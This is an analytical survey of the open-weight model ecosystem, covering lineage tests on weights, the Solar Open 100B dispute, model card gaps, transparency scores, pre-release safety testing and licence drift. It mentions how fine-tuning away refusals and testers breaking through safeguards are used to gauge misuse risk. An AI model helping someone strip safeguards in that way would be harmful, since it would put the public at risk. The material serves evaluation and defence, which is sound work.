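*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these declared links to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct children, 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies. Only two of the 18 have children of their own, and both are fine-tunes. Quantised copies usually have no descendants, because people who want to train a model further tend to start from a higher-precision version.

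The researchers then compared related models by their metadata, the labels for things like task, language and software library. They measured how much metadata each pair shared, giving more weight to rarer terms. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more, on average, than either resembled the parent.

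Laufer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuners tend to change models in the same direction, because sibling models resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. If the changes were random, siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent, since each would have its own set of changes. Child models usually list fewer languages than their parents and shift towards English. The task label differs between parent and child in 23% of cases, and the licence label can change too.

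Documentation gets shorter with each generation. On average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". People who download a distant descendant therefore tend to get less information about a model that has been changed more times.

This evidence is stronger for documentation than for the models themselves, because Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions rather than weights or behaviour. Models fine-tuned with the same program may get the same automatic labels, which would make them look closely related even if they were trained for different tasks. An English-only label also doesn't prove that a model has lost the ability to process French.

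### Testing lineage from the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that when an uploader names no parent, comparing what two models write is an unreliable way to tell whether they are related. Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in the probabilities it assigned to the next token than some models with entirely separate origins did.

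Comparing the weights works better, but a raw similarity score is hard to interpret because nobody knows how similar two unrelated models should be. Zhu and colleagues address this with a permutation test. The test relies on the fact that the order of a network's hidden units, the small calculations inside each layer, is arbitrary. Swapping unit 7 with unit 900, along with their attached weights, leaves the model's output unchanged.

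Two developers who start from different random weights therefore have no reason to end up with similar units in the same positions. A fine-tuner starts with the original's units already in place, and ordinary training leaves them there. The test looks for that shared order:

1. Calculate a similarity score between the weights of the original and the suspect.
2. Shuffle the original's hidden units at random, keeping each unit's weights attached, and calculate the score again.
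3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Count how many of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the first score.

The result is a p-value:

p = (1 + number of permuted scores at least as high) / (1 + number of permutations)

With 99 permutations and no score as high as the first, p = (1 + 0) / (1 + 99) = 0.01. If 24 of the shuffled scores had been as high, p would be 25/100, or 0.25, and the tester would have no good evidence of a connection. (Zhu and colleagues break ties at random, whereas this formula counts every tie against a connection.)

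A p-value of 0.01 means that a pair of independent models would produce a result at least this extreme about once in a hundred tests. It doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that the suspect is a copy. Someone who checked 1,000 unrelated models at that threshold should expect about ten false alarms. More permutations allow a stricter threshold, but each one takes another calculation, and reaching 0.001 requires 999.

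Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a faster version. It pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both models. Combining the results from every layer can give a p-value far too small for a computer to store in the usual format.

They tried these tests on 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. The tests identified all 69 pairs with a common origin among the 210 possible pairs. In a selection of eight pairs, the 99-permutation test gave p-values of 0.01 for all four descendants of Llama 2 and between 0.26 and 0.98 for the four independent models. One descendant, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount originally used to train Llama 2. The faster test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descends from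 Llama 2.

The permutation test needs the weights of both models, so it cannot check a closed service. The models must also have the same architecture. The developer of the original must have started from random weights that favoured no order of the units, and then trained all the units by the same rule. Standard methods meet this condition, but a method that trained unit 1 faster than unit 2 because of its position would not. These requirements for starting weights and training need not hold for the suspect model, so the original's developer can confirm them without trusting the suspect's maker.

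A person can easily hide a copy from this test by fine-tuning the model and then shuffling its hidden units. Shuffling doesn't change the model's behaviour, but the units are no longer in the same order as the original's. Removing units or layers also breaks the comparison. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that a developer trained a model from scratch.

For such cases, Zhu and colleagues offer another test. It runs text through both models and pairs up their units twice, once with each of two sets of internal signals. Shuffling the units reorders both sets in the same way, so the two pairings still agree if the models are related. The test works across different architectures, and it traced the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2 models back to Llama 3.1 8B. It also still detected a fine-tune of Llama 2 after an attempt to disguise it by retraining individual blocks from scratch. The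 test's score has no mathematical guarantee, although it behaved like a p-value on the 141 independent pairs.

### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, accused another Korean company, Upstage, of passing off a Chinese model as its own. Ko claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B came from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. Solar Open was part of a government project that required developers to train models from scratch, and the government was about to eliminate one of the project's five teams.

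The main evidence was the similarity of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the values passing through each layer. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* gives a similarity of 96.8% in certain sections, while Sionic's later account gives 0.99 out of 1. Ko also pointed to similarities in the code.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied the next day by presenting the model's training logs and checkpoints to about 70 industry and government officials and around 2,000 online viewers. According to Digital Today, Kim said that LayerNorm weights make up about 0.0004% of the model and look similar in most language models. The two models shared only about 80,000 of the 196,000 entries in Solar's vocabulary, or 41%, while related models usually share more than 70%. Upstage admitted using some openly licensed Hugging Face code to run the model and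 corrected the attribution.

Ko apologised on 3 January, explaining that the project's national importance had seemed to justify raising the matter before checking further. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* then identified the technical mistake. The original analysis had used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive, so almost any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 even though one rises and the other falls.

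Sionic repeated the comparison after subtracting each list's average, which turns cosine similarity into ordinary correlation. The correlation between Solar and GLM-4.5-Air was about 0.01. Microsoft's unrelated Phi model had a correlation of 0.02 with each of them. INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect's fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, had a correlation of about 1.0 with the original. If Sionic had made these comparisons first, it would have had no reason to accuse Upstage.

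The new figures remove the evidence against Upstage but don't prove that it trained every part of Solar from scratch. Sionic says LayerNorm weights are too small a part of the model to decide the question, and recommends stronger tests. Ko's comparison also doesn't support Kim's argument that the other 99.9996% of the model was completely different, because it never examined those weights. The training logs and checkpoints are better evidence because they show the model developing over time.

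Building on someone else's model would have been unremarkable outside the government project. Upstage had already done so openly with its 2023 model SOLAR 10.7B. The European Open Source AI Index lists Mistral-7B as that model's base.

### Distillation

Weight tests cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs. The new model starts from its own random weights, so it counts as independent under Zhu and colleagues' tests, however much it learned from the other model.

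Moonshot AI has faced accusations of distillation over Kimi K3. When American claims surfaced in July 2026, researchers replied that there was no evidence for them (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). China's commerce ministry responded the same month that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

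Anyone can now download Kimi K3's weights, but they are unlikely to settle the dispute. The best evidence would probably be the accuser's records of who queried its models and how often, which outsiders can't inspect.

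## What developers document and test before release

People who download a model depend on its developer for facts they cannot get from the weights, such as what data it was trained on and how it behaved in tests. Nearly every popular model on Hugging Face has a model card, but developers often leave out details needed to judge the model's risks. Smaller developers usually publish plenty of coding and reasoning scores, but there is much less public information about whether they test their models for dangerous abilities. These tests matter more for open weights than for a hosted service because the developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

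### What a model card helps users decide

Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card in 2019 while working at Google. After they moved to Hugging Face, the hub adopted model cards for its model pages, as Chae, Kim and colleagues recount in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Standard templates may include a section on bias, risks and limitations, but developers don't have to fill it in.

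Each part of a card helps with a different decision:

| Part of the card | What it helps a user decide |
|---|---|
| Base model | Whether to check an earlier model for inherited faults and licence terms |
| Intended use | Whether the developer designed the model for anything like the user's task |
| Training data | Whether the model probably handles the right language and subject, and whether the data could cause privacy or copyright problems |
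| Evaluation results | Whether the model is worth trying, compared with others |
| Limits and risks | What checks or filters to add before relying on the model |
| Licence and use policy | Whether the terms permit the planned use |

Suppose a German insurer wants a model to sort customers' letters. It can rule out models with non-commercial licences before downloading anything, and models trained mostly on English soon after. A high coding score would be almost irrelevant, so the insurer would still have to test models on its own letters. If the developer warns that the model often garbles policy numbers, the insurer can have a clerk check them.

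A vague warning is much less useful. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections contain only general disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content". Developers often don't explain what they tested, how the model failed, or what sort of pressure broke its safeguards. The insurer could not tell from such a disclaimer whether a customer would have to work hard to make the model misbehave or could do it by accident.

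The base-model field also doesn't record distillation. A distilled model may reproduce the behavior of the model whose outputs it was trained on, including which requests it refuses, yet its developer can truthfully leave the field empty. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage problem" and want developers to list both the base model and any models that supplied training text or feedback.

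### How complete the cards are

Developers often neglect a model's limits and how they evaluated it when they write its model card, according to Chae and colleagues, who cite a 2024 analysis of 32,111 cards by Liang and colleagues. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) reports another early study, by Pepe and colleagues, which found that 14% of models declared their training datasets, 18% documented possible biases and 31% specified a licence.

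Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026:

| What the developer provided | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable-use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

These results look much better than the earlier ones, but they cover only very popular models. They don't show that documentation has improved across the millions of other models on the hub.

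Chae and colleagues count 21.2% of the models in their sample as having an acceptable-use policy. The share would be about 40% if they included Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen, whose models make up 19.2% of the sample. They left it out because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. The stricter count seems right for judging cards, since someone who reads only a Qwen card wouldn't learn that the policy exists.

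Chae and colleagues also searched the cards for safety-related words, using a list of risks from the US standards agency NIST. They found words about information security in 288 cards, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and about harmful bias in 183. This is a weak measure of safety work, because a card that says "we did not test for biological risks" could count the same as one that describes a month of testing for them.

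The developer's identity predicted the number of safety words better than the model's popularity did. Meta and Google used many and Qwen's developers used few, while popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. Chae and colleagues conclude that user demand does not drive documentation. They may be right, but all 500 models were already popular, and automated programs made some of the downloads. Comparing popular models with obscure ones might give a different result.

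Users seldom fill the gaps in a model card. Choksi and colleagues found that only 94,997 of 1,122,334 Hugging Face models (8.5%) had any comments or proposed changes. They also point out that developers rarely update a model after release, whereas open-source programmers revise their software continually. A poor original card will therefore probably stay poor, and people who modify the model tend to write even shorter cards.

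### How smaller developers score on transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models, whether in model cards or elsewhere. Thirty-four indicators cover the data, computing and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release.

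The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from a harder test, because the team added new indicators and made several others stricter. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024 the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs reported how much computing and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

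AI21 had the highest score among smaller developers of open models, at 66, up from 25 in 2023. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, according to the blog post *Do know about the AI transparency index?*. Those scores are consistent with the average of 30 that Wan and colleagues give for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. Releasing weights is only one of the 100 indicators, so a company can publish an open-weight model and still get a low score.

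Mistral's score fell by 37 points in a year, a drop of more than two-thirds. Mistral, xAI and Midjourney had the three lowest scores, which averaged 15. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, so Mistral must have scored about 17. Wan and colleagues don't include Mistral among the companies whose flagship model was open, so its score is weak evidence of how well it documents the models it releases openly.

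The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. Wan and colleagues asked each company for a report on its own practices, and had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Mistral and DeepSeek. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Some companies may have scored low only because they declined to write a report, but users would have the same trouble finding the information.

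The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers can ask for documents before signing a contract, but people who download free weights have no such leverage. This could explain why transparency seems to benefit some companies financially even though Chae and colleagues found no link between documentation and downloads.

None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that has trained on the test questions can score well by recalling the answers, and users will then overestimate how well it handles new problems. Most companies published evaluations, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. The index did not include Moonshot, Z.ai, Reflection or Arcee.

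### What smaller developers published in 2026

Training data remains the largest gap in documentation. Reflection disclosed how many tokens it used to train Beam, but Moonshot did not do so for Kimi K3. A token count helps estimate the cost of training but doesn't show which languages, websites or books the developer used. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Fully open models, such as Ai2's, are exceptions.

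Arcee gave researchers another way to investigate Trinity Large by releasing TrueBase alongside it. TrueBase is a copy of the weights from the 10-trillion-token point in training, before Arcee trained the model to follow instructions. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look* suggests that companies in regulated industries could use it for audits. They could compare TrueBase with the finished model to see which behaviours appeared only after the later training, though they still couldn't look up the training data.

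All these developers' evaluations focus mainly on ability. In Arcee's tests, Trinity performed about as well as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, according to Data Phoenix's *Arcee AI released a 400B parameter open source Llama 4 Maverick challenger*. Such scores are weakened by the developer's choice of tests and competitors. Reflection, for example, left DeepSeek out of its efficiency chart.

Mistral was fairly candid about the limits of Large 4, since it published the cyber-defence scores and blind code comparisons in which the model lost to competitors. These results help customers choose between products, but those who have already chosen Large 4 would also need to know when it fails, for example whether it makes more mistakes in long documents or in certain languages.

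The developers' safety information is harder to compare because each released something different. A company that customises Beam can run Reflection's measuring tools before and after its own training to see whether the safeguards have weakened. This is more useful to the company than a single safety score for the original model, which may no longer apply after customisation. But the tools do not replace results from the developer's own tests, and Deutscher's account of the release mentions no such results for biological or cyber risks.

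To check Moonshot's claim that it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, an outsider would need comparable scores from before and after the change. The outsider should also try to restore the skills by fine-tuning, since anyone with the weights can do the same.

Large companies also leave gaps in what they report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that developers of leading models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, such as tests of fairness and privacy. But a large company has more staff than a smaller one to fill these gaps if customers or regulators demand it.

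### Why open weights need different tests

A company that hosts a model can filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw, the company can change the model or switch it off. It can therefore release a model while still somewhat uncertain about how it will behave, and correct mistakes later. Once a developer publishes weights, none of these measures works on the copies other people hold. The developer's tests before release therefore have to catch problems that a hosting company could fix afterwards.

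The most realistic test of a hosted service keeps all the model's filters on, because that is what customers get. But someone who downloads an open model's weights can leave out the filters and train the model to stop refusing requests. A test showing that the model refuses to help make a poison is therefore much less reassuring. Testers need to find out how much help the model could give without those refusals.

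A model's intended use is also a poor guide to what developers should test. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model, to check whether content complies with a written policy, and recommends against using it as a chatbot. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the company tested it as a chatbot anyway, because people with the weights can use it as one.

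OpenAI carried out a more demanding test in 2025 on gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based. It wanted to know whether a malicious person could fine-tune gpt-oss until it reached "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking. High is a danger level in OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company took the attacker's part:

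1. It trained the model adversarially, to estimate the greatest capability an attacker could get out of it.
2. It evaluated the result against the High level.
3. It gave outside assessors the records of the test runs and details of the training method.
4. Over several weeks, it collected their recommendations for improving the method and the evaluations.

OpenAI then released the weights, so it evidently judged the remaining risk acceptable. It had asked the assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the training, because the training took so many resources. The assessors could point out badly designed or missing tests, but they were less able to tell whether a more determined attacker, with better data or more computing power, would have got further.

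That uncertainty affects every test of this kind. The result shows the best that one team could do with the methods of the time, but the weights will still be available when other people invent better methods. A cautious developer would therefore want the model to fall well below a danger level.

Other developers assess how much a release would add to existing risks. Before releasing the weights of its Code World Model, Meta tested whether the model posed the catastrophic risks listed in the company's safety framework and whether it had harmful tendencies. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Meta, 2026), the company concluded that the model added no catastrophic risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem.

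This standard makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model protects almost nobody if anyone can already download an equally capable one. But ten developers could each release a model slightly more capable than the last, truthfully report a negligible increase, and together make a dangerous ability freely available. Smaller developers have a particular interest in the comparison, because most of their models trail those of the leaders. They should still test against a fixed limit, because comparing models only with each other won't reveal when the whole group has crossed it.

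### Safety frameworks and outside testers

In a safety framework, a company commits to certain tests and explains what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. An open-weight developer most needs to state which test results would stop it from publishing the weights.

Such frameworks can be weak even at the largest AI companies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, praised Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed but urged Anthropic to replace vague danger thresholds with numerical ones and to restore the commitments to pause that the company had weakened (*AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Future of Life Institute, 2026).

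A smaller developer can start from a free template. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, released its *Safety Security Framework* (2025) into the public domain, so anyone can copy and adapt it. The template covers how to identify risks, decide whether they are acceptable, protect the model and report the results. It also has sections on qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources for testing and independent assessors. A small company could fill in the document in a few days but would find it much harder to hire the people it describes.

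One cyber evaluation in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) uses eight challenges to measure four skills: reconnaissance, making tools, using them and avoiding detection. Separate results for each skill are more informative than a general hacking score, because a model that can find targets but not break into them needs different precautions from one that can do both. The institute's table lists what each company published, with "None" for some entries.

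Governments also test models before release. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the testing of OpenAI's GPT-5, a closed model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and the safeguards against their misuse. The UK AI Security Institute examined the same kinds of capability and tried to break through the safeguards. Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks models to find their weaknesses, also looked for psychological and social harms. The longest continuous access any outside tester had lasted between two and three weeks.

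OpenAI gave testers several kinds of access, including the ordinary service with its filters on and the same service with them off. The deepest access was to a version of the model without training to refuse harmful requests. This version is the most relevant to an open-weight release because it is closest to what a skilled user could make from the download. A tester with only the ordinary service could badly underestimate the danger.

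Releasing open weights gives smaller developers an advantage in testing, because evaluators don't need permission, an account or special access and can inspect the model's internals as well as its answers. Artificial Analysis, for example, could score Beam without relying on Reflection's charts. However, if an evaluator finds a serious danger after publication, the developer can warn users and improve the next model but cannot withdraw the published one.

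### Whether small companies can afford it

The case against thorough testing is strongest for a company like Arcee. It spent about half its venture capital on Trinity, which took six months to build. According to Data Phoenix, its business had previously been customising models for other companies, and testing for biological risks requires quite different skills. If OpenAI considered the gpt-oss training too resource-intensive to ask outsiders to repeat it, Arcee can hardly do similar training for every release.

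Reflection has far more resources. FutureSearch puts its staff at around 230, up from roughly 60 a year earlier. If a good set of safety tests cost $1 million, that would be 5% of Trinity's entire budget but only about five hours of Reflection's $150 million monthly computing bill. Reflection also has much of the equipment needed for testing. Marshall reports that it ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, isolated computing environments in which Beam could attempt tasks, for training, evaluations and experiments. A lack of money or machines would therefore not be a good reason for Reflection to skip dangerous-capability tests.

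Documentation costs less than testing, so small companies have less reason to leave it out. Critics of mandatory disclosure point out that nutrition labels and privacy notices are expensive to produce and often fail to inform anyone. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards have more expert readers than nutrition labels. They also warn that governments may impose stricter rules if developers disclose too little voluntarily. The safety card they propose mainly covers things a developer already knows, such as which other models influenced the model and how it behaved under realistic misuse, and safety benchmark scores are optional.

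The reply works well for disclosure but doesn't answer the objection about testing. A developer that never tested its model for misuse has no results to put in that part of the card. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers also have an incentive to publish only flattering results. They suggest outside audits, checks by the hubs and community testing, all of which cost money.

Shared test suites would cut the cost of designing tests, since every company could use the same questions and scoring programs. They work best for common dangers and ordinary attempts to get around safeguards. But developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so evaluators would have to keep some questions private. Somebody would also have to update the suites as models improved.

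Staged release takes even less extra effort, because several companies already offer their models on their own servers before publishing the weights. Mistral, for example, could still have cancelled the release of Large 4 during its 23-day preview. The improvements it publicised afterwards concerned coding and reasoning settings, so it is hard to tell how much the preview contributed to safety.

A hosted preview also can't show what people will do with the weights, because testers don't have the weights to fine-tune. Before release, a developer could give a few trusted evaluators the weights or let them fine-tune the model on its servers. This would take some staff time, delay the release by a few weeks, and raise the risk of a leak. Someone would also have to pay the evaluators. For a developer the size of Arcee, a government institute or a shared fund seems the most realistic source of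 funding.

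## Licences and what happens to them downstream

The licence on an open-weight model determines what people who download the model may legally do with it. Some developers ask for little more than credit. Others ban certain uses, require large companies to sign a separate agreement, or keep commercial use for themselves. People who modify and republish a model often leave these conditions out, and it is unclear how many of the conditions a court would enforce against someone who never dealt with the developer.

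### What current licences demand

| Type | What the user must do | Operative words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Keep the licence text and copyright notice | "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" (MIT) | Z.ai's GLM-5 |
| Permissive with a commercial trigger | Show the model's name in very large products | "prominently display" (modified MIT) | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 |
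| Use-restricted | Avoid listed harmful uses and pass the same bans on to later users | "as an enforceable provision" (OpenRAIL) | Stable Diffusion v1-4 |
| Company community licence | Follow the company's own rules on use, naming and size | "Built with Meta Llama 3" | Llama 3 |
| Non-commercial | Make no commercial use of the model | "for NonCommercial purposes only" (Creative Commons) | Many research models |

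Apache 2.0, the other common permissive licence, also covers patents that contributors hold on their work, and requires people who change files to say so. Company licences can combine several conditions. According to Choksi and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 licence excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users, forbids using the model's outputs to train other models, and requires fine-tuners to put "Llama 3" in the names of their versions.

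Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, sorted 605,367 Hugging Face models by licence and found that 62.8% had permissive licences, 19.0% had licences written specifically for machine learning, and 3.1% had non-commercial ones. But Longpre and colleagues found that unrestricted licences were losing share of downloads, mainly to licences with acceptable-use policies. Both findings can be true because a small number of models account for most downloads.

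Moonshot AI's terms have become stricter. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with an added paragraph that requires a company to show "Kimi K2" in the interface of any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Maffulli (2025) raised the clause on the Open Source Initiative's licence mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?*. Badgeware is software whose users must display its maker's brand. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of licences, lists the modified licence as "Permissive", so a company that checks only the category could miss the requirement to display the name.

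Moonshot AI no longer calls its licence for Kimi K3 "modified MIT" (Willison, 2026). It kept the naming rule and added another for companies that sell access to the model. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. The limit applies to all of the group's revenue, so a cloud company with $30 million in sales would exceed it even if K3 brought in only $1,000. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls this limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt from both rules.

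On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison counted seven providers on OpenRouter, most of them charging the same as Moonshot. Hosts of a freely licensed model would normally try to undercut each other, so the matching prices may mean that the separate agreements protect Moonshot's income. It may also be that the providers had very little time to compete.

Among the other main releases of 2026, Arcee's Trinity Large and Reflection's Beam have the Apache 2.0 licence, and Z.ai released GLM-5 under MIT. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry lists the model, released in January, under a modified MIT licence. Mistral planned a custom licence for Large 4. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot would release the model "under an open license", but the model's Hugging Face page lists Moonshot's own licence.

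### How a licence reaches people who never met the developer

Most people who use an open-weight model never contact its developer or sign anything, so the developer relies on copyright to bind them. Copying a protected work requires the owner's permission, which a public licence gives on conditions. People who ignore the conditions may lose that permission, and the owner can then sue them for infringement.

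Courts have enforced open-source licences on ordinary software. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites the American case *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which the court treated the conditions of an open-source licence as enforceable under copyright. In *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), a French appeal court awarded substantial damages for breaches of the GPL, a licence that requires people who share modified versions to do so on the same terms.

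A developer also needs the conditions to reach people who get a modified copy from someone else. Permissive licences do this by requiring anyone who passes on the model to include the licence text and copyright notice. Stricter licences use pass-through clauses. Google's Gemma licence, as Laufer and colleagues quote it, requires redistributors to "provide all third party recipients of Gemma or Model Derivatives a copy" of the licence. OpenRAIL requires redistributors to include the use restrictions in their own terms.

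Requiring fine-tuners to put "Llama 3" in a model's name lets visitors see where the model came from, even if the base-model field is empty. Moonshot's rule instead gives the company publicity in the products of its largest users. Both duties depend on downstream developers doing what they promised, because the original developer usually doesn't know who they are.

### Whether copyright protects weights

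Copyright may not protect weights. It protects creative work, and American law requires a human author. People write the training program and choose the data, but the program sets the billions of numbers automatically. A developer could argue that the weights express its choices about data and design. An opponent could reply that those choices describe a method, which copyright does not protect, and that nobody chose the individual numbers. Courts do not appear to have settled the question.

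There is a separate dispute, important to authors and publishers who want to sue developers, over whether weights contain copies of the material used to train them. Resolving it would not settle whether the developer owns anything in the weights, but a developer that infringed someone else's copyright might be unable to give its users a valid licence to everything in the model.

If copyright does not protect weights, a developer could still enforce its licence as a contract, but a contract generally binds only people who agreed to it. Gated access gives the developer a record of each user accepting the terms, but it has no such record for people who get the model elsewhere. Choksi and colleagues found users on the Llama 3 page directing people to re-uploaded copies after Meta had refused them access.

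The developer would also have to show what it lost from the breach. Moonshot could point to the fee that a hosting company would otherwise have paid. Meta would find it much harder to calculate its loss when someone uses a free model for a banned purpose. The legal scholars Henderson and Lemley argue that many restrictions in AI terms of use are legally fragile (cited in Jewitt et al., 2026). Trade-secret law is unlikely to help either, since the developer has published the weights.

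Copyright probably still protects the handwritten code and documentation that come with a model. That protection gives the developer only limited control, because a company that wanted to ignore the licence could write its own code to run the weights.

### From a restricted model to a commercial app

Laufer and colleagues found that Google's restrictive Gemma licence most often changes to Apache 2.0 or MIT in derivative models. For example, a hobbyist might fine-tune a Gemma model released under that licence and publish the result with an MIT label. A company might then use it to sell a sexual chatbot, which Google's licence specifically forbids.

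1. **The hobbyist downloads Gemma.** The hobbyist owes Google compliance with its use policy, and must pass on the agreement with any modified version. Google could enforce these duties under the contract that the hobbyist accepted, and under copyright too if the weights qualify.
2. **The hobbyist publishes the fine-tune as MIT.** This breaks the promise to pass on Google's terms. The MIT label can give other people rights to whatever the hobbyist added, but cannot cancel Google's conditions on the original. Only Google could enforce those conditions.
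3. **The company sells the chatbot.** It owes the hobbyist the MIT notice if it distributes copies of the model. If copyright protects the weights, it also owes Google compliance with the original restrictions, and Google could sue it for infringement. If copyright does not protect them, Google probably has no claim under the licence against the company, which never agreed to its terms.

The company could argue that it relied on the MIT label in good faith. That might reduce the damages, but it is not usually a complete defence in copyright law. The company also could not easily recover its losses from the hobbyist, because the MIT licence offers the work "as is", with no promise that it doesn't infringe anyone's rights.

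Without copyright, Google would have only a contract claim against the hobbyist, who may be anonymous or have no money. People harmed by the chatbot would have no obvious right to enforce Google's licence in either case, though other laws might help them. If the hobbyist had declared the base model, the company could have avoided most of this risk by tracing the model back to Gemma and reading the original terms.

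### How often licences change

Laufer and colleagues compared the licence labels of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models on Hugging Face. The labels differed in 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000. The changes tended strongly to be from restrictive licences, such as those for Llama and Gemma, to permissive licences or ones that require sharing on the same terms. Some models with non-commercial licences had children labelled MIT, a licence that allows people to sell copies.

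Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure to be open influences developers more than fear of being sued. Carelessness could produce the same pattern, since fine-tuners who pick a familiar licence will often choose Apache or MIT. The study found that about 85% of derived models kept their parent model's licence, so most fine-tuners at least copied the licence label.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues followed licences further, into software applications. They collected details of about 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets up to April 2025, then picked 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for programs that mentioned them. To exclude programs that mentioned a model only in a comment, they checked that the code loaded it. They compared each model's licence with the application's, using a table of which licences are compatible.

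Licences conflicted in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application, or 35.5%. In 84.9% of these conflicts, a model with a machine-learning licence was used in an application with a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of applications using models with machine-learning licences kept a licence of that kind. Licences conflicted in 17.5% of links between datasets and models.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers read machine-learning licences. The rate was 1.1% with a table from an earlier study and 3.2% with one from the European Union. Jewitt and colleagues argue, fairly, that these tables leave out the special terms of AI licences. But if they did not count the pattern of machine-learning to permissive licences, their rate would fall to about 5.3%.

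Many of the applications may also be doing nothing wrong. A program on GitHub often doesn't include the model's weights, but downloads them from the model's original Hugging Face page when someone runs it. The programmer can license that code under MIT without licensing the weights. The study is good evidence that restrictions become less visible in applications, but it probably overstates how often programmers break the law.

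Changing the application's licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts, according to Jewitt and colleagues. It would not help in the remaining cases, such as when a company builds a commercial product on a model licensed only for non-commercial use. The company must then find another model or get permission.

### Missing licence texts

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked at a simpler problem, which is whether permissively labelled models come with the documents their licences require. They traced chains from datasets through models to GitHub applications and kept those in which every part had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label. They then scanned the files for the full licence text and a copyright notice:

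| | Number checked | Had the licence text | Had both text and notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

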